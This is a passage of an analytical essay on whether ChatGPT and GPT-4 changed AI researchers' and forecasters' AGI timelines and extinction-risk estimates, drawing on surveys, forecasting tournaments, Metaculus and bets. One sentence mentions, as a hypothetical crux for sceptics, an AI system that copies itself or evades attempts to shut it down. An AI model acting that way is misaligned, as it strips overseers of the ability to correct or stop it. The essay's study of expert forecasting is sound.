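The 2022 survey closed nearly four months before ChatGPT's release, so neither the chatbot nor GPT-4 can have influenced the answers. Almost half of the respondents to the question about HLMI's long-run effects gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome on the scale of human extinction. The disclosure explanation depends on experts having been privately concerned before ChatGPT, and many of these respondents were. Grace and colleagues also cite a separate 2022 survey of computational linguists, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

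But researchers can give a probability of extinction on a questionnaire without being worried about it. Only about one in ten respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the rest may never have put a number on human extinction until AI Impacts asked for one. In 2022, 59% of respondents believed that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research, and 55% did in 2023. Some of them were presumably thinking of the general public's concerns and not their colleagues'. Even so, it would be a stretch to say that researchers who gave extinction a 5% chance, thought most talk of it was confused and carried on with their work were already worried and waiting until it was acceptable to say so.

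Disclosure of existing views explains the shift in timelines less well. A researcher who already privately expected human-level AI by 2047 could have said so in an anonymous survey in 2022 without risking their reputation. Some people may not trust a promise of anonymity, and they might have answered more frankly as the subject became respectable. But then the answers about extinction should have risen the most, since that was what people were mocked for, and they went down instead.

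### Different people, different answers?

AI Impacts put the same questions to a fresh sample each time, a design called a *repeated cross-section*. Some people may have answered both surveys, but Grace and colleagues compare the two groups as a whole and don't track how each person's answers changed. The average could have moved because people changed their minds or because different people replied.

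The expansion from two venues to six probably explains little of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. But the NeurIPS and ICML researchers who responded in 2023 were not necessarily the same people who responded in 2022. The median respondent in the preprint had worked in their area for only five years, so some of those who answered in 2023 had no earlier professional opinion to revise.

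A shift in respondents' nationality would not be enough to explain the result. In 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these respondents to including only them, which it did not, that difference would account for only about eleven of the thirteen years.

The change in how the team treated answers of "never" cannot explain the earlier date in 2023 either. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the most distant year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. If anything, this change made the 2023 date later than it would otherwise have been.

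Drop-outs are a bigger problem, though mainly for the comparison of risk. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. Of the 738 people in the 2022 survey, 711 answered at least one question about timing, but only 559 answered the one about how good or bad HLMI would be. About 268 of those 559 (48%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if all 179 missing people would have given less than 10%, to 61%, if they would all have given 10% or more. The 2023 share was 38%, so the apparent fall from 48% may have been much steeper or may not have happened.

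Neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts makes a similar worst-case calculation for 2023, when so few people dropped out that the median stays at 5% whatever the missing respondents believed. The same calculation for 2022 leaves the median much less certain. It seems safest to conclude that researchers' estimates of the danger did not visibly rise, and to put little weight on the apparent fall.

More than four-fifths of the researchers invited in either year did not respond. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion article in Scientific American, suggested that the results might be biased towards alarm. AI Impacts has well-known ties to people who work on AI risk, and Grace thinks such people are probably more likely to take part. But respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk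 of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The comparison between years depends less on the size of the bias than on whether it changed. If the uproar of 2023 had led more worried people to take part, the estimates of risk should have gone up.

An influx of enthusiasts is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the 2023 results. ChatGPT may have made people who were excited about AI more willing to fill in a survey about its future. They would have brought short timelines and optimistic expectations, the combination that appeared in 2023. The vague invitation would not have put them off, and the promise of $50 probably attracted people of every opinion, but neither fact rules out this explanation. Only surveying the same researchers twice could do so.

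I would be surprised if this accounted for most of the thirteen years, given how stable the date had been from 2016 to 2022.

 

### After both statements

By October 2023, the respondents had seen not only GPT-4 but also Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released since the previous survey. Both public statements had made headlines, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union had begun to discuss regulation. The thirteen-year shift in the respondents' forecast could have happened in a single week of December 2022 or gradually until the following autumn.

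The surveys fit two sequences of events. Researchers may have shortened their timelines in the winter and signed in the spring, in which case the models could have led to the signatures by changing their beliefs. Or they may have shortened them in June because Hinton and Bengio had just sounded the alarm, in which case the statements helped cause the change rather than resulting from it. Finding out when the timelines shortened would require forecasts that people revised as each model came out.

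The survey respondents were also a different group from the signatories. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, and 39% chose a faster one. Only 5% wanted progress to be much slower, so most of these researchers were unlikely to support a halt.

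A few hundred researchers could also have changed their minds without noticeably moving the survey average. Suppose that 200 out of 20,000 researchers raised their conditional risk from 5% to 50% because of GPT-4, and all of them signed the extinction-risk statement. The average across the field would rise by less than half a percentage point. The flat risk estimates are therefore good evidence that AI researchers in general did not come to see human-level AI as more dangerous in itself, but weak evidence about the people whose names made the news.

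### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people invited by mistake.

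The date for HLMI had moved another five years earlier in fourteen months, to 2042, and the date for full automation of labour had moved earlier to 2098. This suggests that the previous shift was more than a brief reaction to the excitement of 2023, because timelines should otherwise have lengthened once the novelty wore off. But five years is a small enough change that the survey method could have affected it, especially with a lower response rate. The team also warned that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team found names.

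This time the estimates of danger rose as well. On the question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, with no time limit, the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the same survey, gives matching figures.

The doubling of the median reflects a small shift in answers. Across all three versions of the extinction question, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Because so many people answered in round numbers, this rise of about four points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

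Other answers changed only a little. Support for more safety research reached 72%. The share who preferred slower progress stayed about the same, at 34%, but the group within it that wanted much slower progress grew from 5% to 9%. Portfolio also cites a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Many researchers evidently still considered extinction a real possibility, even though it was not their main concern.

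The higher estimates of extinction risk in December 2024, whatever their cause, can't explain why anyone signed a statement in the spring of 2023. They appeared more than a year and a half after the second public statement, and a survey in October 2023 had shown no such rise.

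## Forecasters questioned before and after ChatGPT

Only a *panel*, a study that questions the same people more than once, can show whether individuals changed their minds. The closest thing to a panel from the months around ChatGPT's release is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute then sent the participants a follow-up survey, and ChatGPT came out while responses were still coming in, but the survey repeated almost none of the tournament's questions about AI.

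### The tournament and its follow-up

Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or large-scale risks in general. The other 80 were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly about near-term politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and good written arguments. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, thirty days before ChatGPT's release.

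One question was about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Participants gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The follow-up, from November 2022 to February 2023, asked instead for the probability of AGI by 2070, and defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would transform the world as profoundly.

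*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers from both rounds. The tournament figures cover only people who also answered the follow-up, while the follow-up figures cover everyone who answered it.

| Question | Round | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Tournament | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Tournament | 21% | 45.5% |
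| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | Tournament | 74.9% | 86% |
| AGI by 2070 | Follow-up | 13% | 25% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2100 | Tournament | 2.75% | 16.9% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2100 | Follow-up | 3% | 10% |

The superforecasters gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050 before ChatGPT and a 13% chance by 2070 after it. The change in the question's wording is a likelier explanation for the drop than greater scepticism, because a machine might convince Bostrom, as the tournament's question required, long before it was cheap enough to replace every worker, as the follow-up's required. The follow-up also drew more answers, from 78 superforecasters and 59 experts. For each year in the tournament's AGI question, only 26 to 31 superforecasters and 12 to 14 experts answered, and only five of those experts specialised in AI.

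Only the question about economic growth was the same both times. The superforecasters' median hardly moved. The experts' median fell, but only ten experts answered in the tournament, compared with 58 in the follow-up. The tournament median was therefore just the average of the middle two answers.

The follow-up answers also contradict one another. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100, though the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. The institute had dropped the rewards and team discussions by then, which may have made people less careful.

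If ChatGPT had convinced these forecasters that an economic explosion was likely, their answers to the growth question should have shown it, but they did not. A smaller change could easily have gone unnoticed. Some people may have replied before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. Everyone replied before GPT-4's release in March, so the follow-up cannot measure GPT-4's effect.

The tournament contains a cleaner comparison, from several months earlier. Participants forecast the best score that any AI system would achieve by 2024 on MATH, a set of math competition problems. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters were 95% confident that the score would be no higher than 55%. That month, a language model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. By the final stage, around October, the superforecasters expected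 much higher scores. One participant noted how badly earlier forecasters had done on the same test and took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

These forecasters changed their predictions before ChatGPT existed, and the change was recorded at the time. But the predictions were about scores on one test, and a forecaster could revise them without changing their timeline for human-level AI.

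### How far timelines had moved before ChatGPT

Public forecasts help to date the change. On the website Metaculus, anyone can submit predictions and revise them at any time, and the site combines them into a community estimate. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters predict when a single system will pass tests including a form of Turing test, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A separate question about general AI has harder tests, including a two-hour conversation in which a judge tries to expose the machine, and robotic tasks such as assembling a car from instructions.

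The table shows the forecasts for both questions. Those from early 2022 and from after GPT-4 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and those from October 2022 come from Hadshar.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

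The forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost seventeen years earlier in about a year. Roughly 85% of that change came before ChatGPT's release, as did about two-thirds of the change for general AI.

Most of the early change in the forecast happened within a few weeks. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported that the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2036 on 12 April. Six days later it was 2033, according to the forecasting column *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) records it moving from November to June 2032 on the afternoon of 19 April, and reaching January 2029 two months later.

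New evidence appeared in those weeks. *Mantic Monday* lists DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a large language model; and Chinchilla, a research result suggesting that developers could get better models from the same amount of computing power. A team in the tournament also mentioned that Gato, a model that could do many different kinds of task, had surprised people on Metaculus. The forecasters changed their forecasts when this evidence arrived, as forecasters who learn from evidence should.

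The column's author was not sure the models explained the fall, because none of them seemed to him a bigger advance than GPT-3 had been. He suspected an information cascade, in which people copy one another's alarm, because many Metaculus forecasters read the same website he did, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, had just published a despairing post.

Metaculus, like the AI Impacts surveys, did not follow a fixed group of people. A commenter on Leong's post counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month earlier. If the newcomers had short timelines, the community date would have moved earlier even if nobody had revised a forecast.

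The choice of early 2022 as a starting point also affects the result. Other commenters noted that the same date had been 2032 in August 2020 and had drifted to 2047 by October 2021, so some of the fall in April 2022 reversed that drift. Measured from the 2020 low instead, the date moved about four years earlier before ChatGPT and another two or three years earlier after it, which attributes a much larger share of the change to the chatbots.

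On 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI was 30 October 2027. The blogger who recorded it had asked whether ChatGPT had made a difference and concluded, "If so, not by much." *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that by 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out, the expected wait was a little over two years. In December it had been almost five. The change of about two years was much smaller than the one in spring 2022, but it cut the remaining wait by about half.

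GPT-4 is the most obvious explanation for that second change, but people may also have taken a few months to understand what ChatGPT could do. The dated forecasts are too far apart to distinguish between the two explanations.

One commenter on Leong's later post looked at a graph of the forecasts for general AI and saw a steep drop in early 2022, followed by little but noise. Another placed the turning point in December 2021, before the release of any model that might explain it, but individual forecasts varied too much to identify the exact month.

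Any Metaculus forecasters who also grew worried about the danger in April 2022 would be as hard to classify as the engineer with the GPT-4 prototype. AI systems, or other people's reactions to them, would have changed their minds, but before ChatGPT was released.

By summer 2022, the enthusiasts who watched every new model had reacted, but most AI researchers apparently had not. The AI Impacts survey that summer came after the steepest fall on Metaculus, yet its date for HLMI was still 2060. The two groups were forecasting different things, but one would expect this order if evidence reaches attentive people first.

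### Were GPT-4's scores a surprise?

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had been testing forecasts of AI progress since 2021, when he paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would achieve on several tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. On one test, MATH, they predicted a top score of 12.7% for 2022. The result was 50.3%, far outside the range they had thought likely. Steinhardt says he and other experts he talked to had also expected a lower score.

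So on 17 July 2022, more than four months before ChatGPT, he published his own forecasts for June 2023, giving probabilities across the full range of possible scores. When the forecasts came due, the MATH record was 69.6%, set by a system that OpenAI had built by training GPT-4 further. This score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. GPT-4 itself held the record on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, with a score at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The Metaculus community had made similar forecasts on the same date and did slightly better than he did.

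There is a limit to how much an expected result can change a belief. By Bayes' rule, a result cannot multiply the probability of any claim by more than one divided by the chance the person gave that result beforehand. Steinhardt had given a 59% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one:

largest possible increase = 1 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.7 times

If someone with those expectations put the chance of human-level AI within twenty years at 20%, learning that the score was at least 69.6% could raise that estimate to 34% at most. The MMLU result, to which he had given a 34% chance, could raise it from 20% to 59% at most. Reaching either maximum would require having been certain of such a score if human-level AI was close. A realistic increase would be much smaller, and the two scores come largely from the same model, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

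By contrast, forecasters had considered the 2022 jump from 7% to 50% so unlikely that Bayes' rule put almost no limit on how much it could change their views. On mathematics, at least, the result that gave forecasters the most reason to reconsider came before ChatGPT.

Steinhardt warns that two successful predictions are not many. The professional forecasters made their second attempt a month after he did, and again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt noticed that experts had forecast badly in hallway conversations but fairly well when they had to write down numbers for small rewards. So an expert who was astonished by GPT-4 in 2023 may never have worked out in 2022 what to expect.

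Exam scores may not be what changed people's minds, either. A forecaster could predict the MATH record correctly and still be unprepared for what it was like to talk to the system that set it. A few people also knew results before they were public. One commenter on Steinhardt's post took part in the tournament but skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public".

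### Eight weeks of argument after GPT-4

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI was common, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

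*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, FRI, 2024) reports how participants changed their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
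| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had moved substantially towards the other. Many who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the discussion.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4. The pause letter was presumably part of that response. A researcher could therefore have shortened their timeline because of GPT-4, signed a public warning, and still ended the spring slightly less worried than before. Some of the AI Impacts respondents may have reasoned similarly, which would help explain why their risk estimates did not rise.

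The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

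Participants also looked for *cruxes*, events before 2030 that would change their estimates of the danger. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration, such as an AI system that copied itself or evaded attempts to shut it down. Progress in many other AI abilities did not look like a strong crux for either group. So by their own account, a better chatbot would not change their minds about extinction, even if it brought human-level AI closer.

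Both groups expected to learn a good deal from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind by someone whose judgement they trust would suggest new information. Hinton's alarm could have been similar evidence for his colleagues.

The project began after GPT-4's release, and the institute published no earlier estimates for the same 22 people, so its results can't show whether GPT-4 changed anyone's mind. A concerned participant who began the project at 25% might have held that view for a decade or might have been at 5% the previous November. The estimates do show that informed people could know about GPT-4 and still differ by a factor of about two hundred. But the gap between the groups isn't evidence of GPT-4's effect, because the institute chose people who disagreed.

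### Later dates, and a proper panel

Since 2023, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI has moved later again. It was October 2027 in February 2025, April 2027 that August, and October 2027 again by the end of October 2025. The site's list of questions from 26 July 2026 showed August 2028. January 2026, the date forecast in spring 2023 after GPT-4's release, had passed without a system that met the conditions. Each of these later forecasts put weakly general AI about one and a half to three years away, as the spring 2023 forecast had.

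Some of the delay may come from the tests rather than from slower progress in AI. A team in the 2022 tournament, considering a question that also included Montezuma's Revenge, pointed out that researchers might lose interest in that game. The forecast date for general AI has been steadier, moving only from July 2032 in February 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026.

Individual forecasters have changed direction too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks the published estimates of named people, reports that timelines shortened in 2023 and 2024 and lengthened in 2025. Everyone in the collection who revised an estimate between January and April 2026 shortened it. These people announce their timelines in public, so they are hardly typical. But the pattern is hard to explain as disclosure of beliefs they already held. Once it had become acceptable to expect human-level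 AI soon, someone merely revealing an old belief had no reason to move their estimate later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament on 38 near-term questions with known answers and found that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. They therefore had good reason to revise their views after October 2022, whether or not they did.

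Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the kind of study that would have been useful in 2022. In April and May 2026, it repeated a first-round question about how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

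Some participants' estimates changed by more than those small average rises. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their estimates by more than a full level and 11% lowered them by as much. A survey that questioned different people each time would have found only the small average increase. Likewise, the median risk stayed at 5% between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, but some people may have become alarmed while others became calmer.

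The panel's first forecast for AGI was much later than Metaculus's. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the median expert's overall chance of AGI would reach 50% somewhat later than 2050. The institute had not asked this question before, so it is not yet possible to tell whether panellists have changed their views.

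In a later round, held in May and June 2026 and reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists on both sides explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Suppose a forecaster with these two estimates considers only these two scenarios and, after seeing a new model, raises the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%, even though they had changed their mind only about the speed of progress.

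## Surprise at GPT-4 among people who tested it

Few of the people who tried GPT-4 in its first weeks had written down what they expected it to do. Many said afterwards that it had astonished them, but that is easy to say, and people misremember what they had expected. A bet or forecast from before the release is better evidence because it can be checked.

### Caplan's bet on exam grades

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a bet of this kind. He had given ChatGPT the midterm exam from his autumn 2022 course on labour economics, and it earned a D. Caplan explained in *AI Bet!* that he thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed. In January 2023 they agreed that Caplan would give his six most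 recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. If the AI gets an A on at least five, Caplan will owe Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett will owe Caplan $500.

After GPT-4 came out in March, a reader of Caplan's blog used it to retake the midterm, and Caplan gave it 73 out of 100. An A required 60, and only three of his students scored higher. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He refused to concede the bet, but he put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

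Caplan accepted even stakes in January, so he presumably gave the AI at most a 50% chance of passing, or odds of 1. By March he gave it 85–90%, or odds of about 5.7 to 9, so GPT-4's grade had multiplied his odds by roughly 5.7 or more. If he started at 20%, which fits the tone of his January post better, the grade multiplied them by about 23 or more. These are odds on an AI passing economics exams, not on human-level AI.

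Caplan first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post, which contained the answers. So in April he gave it a midterm that he had never discussed online. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, higher than anyone in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Barnett had graded the first exam himself, imitating Caplan's strictness, and had also given it an A. But he wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure GPT-4 could win him the bet.

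One professor's exams are a narrow test of GPT-4. It got full marks on two questions about other economists' published arguments, but only 3 out of 10 on a basic supply-and-demand question about licensing car mechanics. An economist at the University of Rochester had a reader give GPT-4 questions from recent final exams, and it scored 4 out of 90. The resulting blog post, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, told students to stop worrying. If the Rochester economist had made the bet, it would probably not have become a well-known story about AI.

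People can also lose a bet because they chose a poor measure. In 2022, Barnett and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, bet on slow AI progress and did badly. On the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them said that his timelines had been too long, but also that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. By February 2025, traders on the same site gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning the exam bet.

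### Gates and the biology exam

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, saw an unreleased version of GPT months before Caplan made his bet. In a March 2023 essay, which the personnel managers' association SHRM reprinted as *The Age of AI has Begun*, he recalled challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to build an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without specific training on the questions. American pupils take the exam for university credit. According to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, he thought passing would take critical thinking and expected the challenge to keep OpenAI busy for two or three years.

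OpenAI was ready by September. In a passage quoted by Zee News, Gates describes watching "in awe" as the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then wrote outstanding answers to six open-ended ones. In the part of the essay that OODA Loop reprints, he writes that an outside expert gave the model a 5, the highest mark.

The challenge is firmer evidence than his awe, because Gates set it before he knew the result and OpenAI's staff would have known if he had made it up. But he published his estimate of two or three years only after the model had passed. If we take him at his word and assume he thought OpenAI equally likely to succeed in any given month, with an average wait of thirty months, he would have given it about a 10% chance of succeeding within three months. The result would then have been a real surprise, but not an extreme one. Part of the surprise was also about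 OpenAI's schedule, since the company was already building the model when he issued the challenge.

### Microsoft's researchers and the *Sparks* paper

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, first used GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, as chair of the committee that examines the company's AI for safety and fairness. He wrote in *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (Horvitz, 2023) that GPT-4 left him "awestruck". He saw a large jump from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and compared it to a phase transition in physics, such as water turning to ice.

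Horvitz also wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) with thirteen others at Microsoft. They released it on 22 March, the date of the pause letter, which cites it. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 on tasks that they thought it could not have memorised. In one, they asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top, whereas ChatGPT proposed balancing eggs on the nail. They also asked GPT-4 three times over about a month to write code that draws a unicorn, and the drawings improved as OpenAI refined the model. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence.

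The researchers published their questions and GPT-4's answers, so readers can judge the examples for themselves, which isn't possible with Horvitz's account of his awe. But the researchers had made no forecasts beforehand, and they admitted their method was somewhat subjective and informal. Outsiders also had no access to the early version of GPT-4 that the researchers tested.

Microsoft stood to gain from these reports. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) mentions OpenAI's $10 billion deal with the company, which was building the technology into Office and its search engine. Horvitz and Gates may well have been as amazed as they said, but their amazement was also good publicity. Caplan is a more convincing witness because what surprised him also put $500 and his perfect record of 23 settled bets at risk.

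### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI's published scores were weaker evidence than they appeared. At GPT-4's launch, the company announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the comparison came from February exams, when many candidates are retaking a test they failed in July. Repeat takers tend to score lower.

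| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile |
|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th |
| July candidates | below 69th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th |

On the essays alone, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

GPT-4's total was still high enough to pass. But a researcher who became alarmed in March 2023 because GPT-4 had reportedly outscored 90% of aspiring lawyers was reacting partly to a comparison that overstated its performance. The later correction doesn't alter the fact that the researcher changed their mind, but it affects how much outsiders should learn from that researcher's signature. Caplan, Horvitz and others who tested the model themselves did not need the percentile to judge it.

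### What people with earlier access should have learned

If the models changed people's minds, those with early access to GPT-4 should have changed theirs early. Something else would then have to explain why they spoke only in the spring of 2023. Early access is therefore an argument that they were disclosing views they already held.

The argument works well for ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that staff saw it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. Her colleague Liam Fedus said they had not wanted to oversell it as a big fundamental advance. Some employees, desensitised by using the most advanced systems every day, even thought that a chatbot built on such an old model might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*.

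LeCun took a similar view in January 2023. He said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar language models, according to *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’* (Carpenter, 2023) and Popular Science. Meta had released a chatbot months earlier that flopped, and had withdrawn another language model after three days. A specialist who followed the field closely should therefore have known before December 2022 that a machine could write fluent prose.

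But LeCun was talking about underlying techniques, which can produce new abilities even when they are well known. University researchers also couldn't try Google's internal models, and many who could have paid to use OpenAI's older ones never did. For them, ChatGPT was new evidence in practice, even if they could have found most of it earlier.

GPT-4 got an A on an exam that ChatGPT had got a D on three months earlier. Horvitz already knew ChatGPT's underlying model and still found GPT-4 a leap. Before March 2023, only OpenAI, its partners and a limited number of invited testers could have known this, so for most signatories of the two statements the evidence became available that spring.

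### The early testers who signed

Horvitz arranged for twenty outside experts to try GPT-4 in confidence before its release and to write essays for a collection called the AI Anthology. Microsoft (2023) lists the contributors, including the mathematician Terence Tao, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, and describes none of them as a computer scientist. Microsoft published the essays at the end of May, just as the extinction-risk statement appeared.

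The table shows when these testers saw the model and whether they signed that statement. The last column comes from the October 2024 version of the Center for AI Safety's online list, which displays several hundred names and hides the rest behind a button.

| Early tester | First saw the model | First published account | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | September 2022 | March 2023 | Yes |
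| Eric Horvitz | Autumn 2022 | March 2023 | Yes |
| Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and James Pennebaker (AI Anthology) | Before the March release | May 2023 | Yes |
| The other seventeen essayists | Before the March release | May 2023 | Not among the names displayed |

Three out of twenty essayists is a small share, but it is hard to interpret. Horvitz had asked them how AI might help humanity flourish and how society could get the greatest benefit from it, so their essays were unlikely to dwell on extinction. He may also have chosen people he expected to be hopeful. The center's list gives no dates, and people could add their names after May 2023.

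More than two dozen people on the same list give OpenAI as their employer, including Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the chief technology officer Mira Murati. Any of them who became alarmed while building GPT-4 in 2022 were in the same position as the engineer with the prototype.

Confidentiality explains some of the testers' silence. Gates published his essay a week after GPT-4's release, and the *Sparks* paper followed a day later. The fourteen people who wrote it could hardly have done the experiments and written them up in eight days, so they had evidently been waiting for permission to publish. Testers who had promised not to describe GPT-4 could still say that AI in general worried them, but without giving the reason they would have sounded much like anyone else who said so.

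The wait from March to the end of May is less puzzling than it seems, because until 30 May the only prominent petition was the pause letter, which executives at Microsoft or OpenAI had obvious reasons not to sign. People may have become worried long before there was a statement they were willing to sign.

Some testers may also have needed time to think. Horvitz writes that he explored problems in medicine, education and the sciences while his wider team studied safety and fairness. He began to consider the effects on society as he came to see how much difference the model and its successors might make. People at OpenAI were also surprised in December, though by the public's response rather than by the model. Heaven reports that nobody there had expected a viral hit and that the company had been scrambling to catch up since. An insider who knew what ChatGPT could do might still have been disturbed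 by how fast competitors rushed to copy it.

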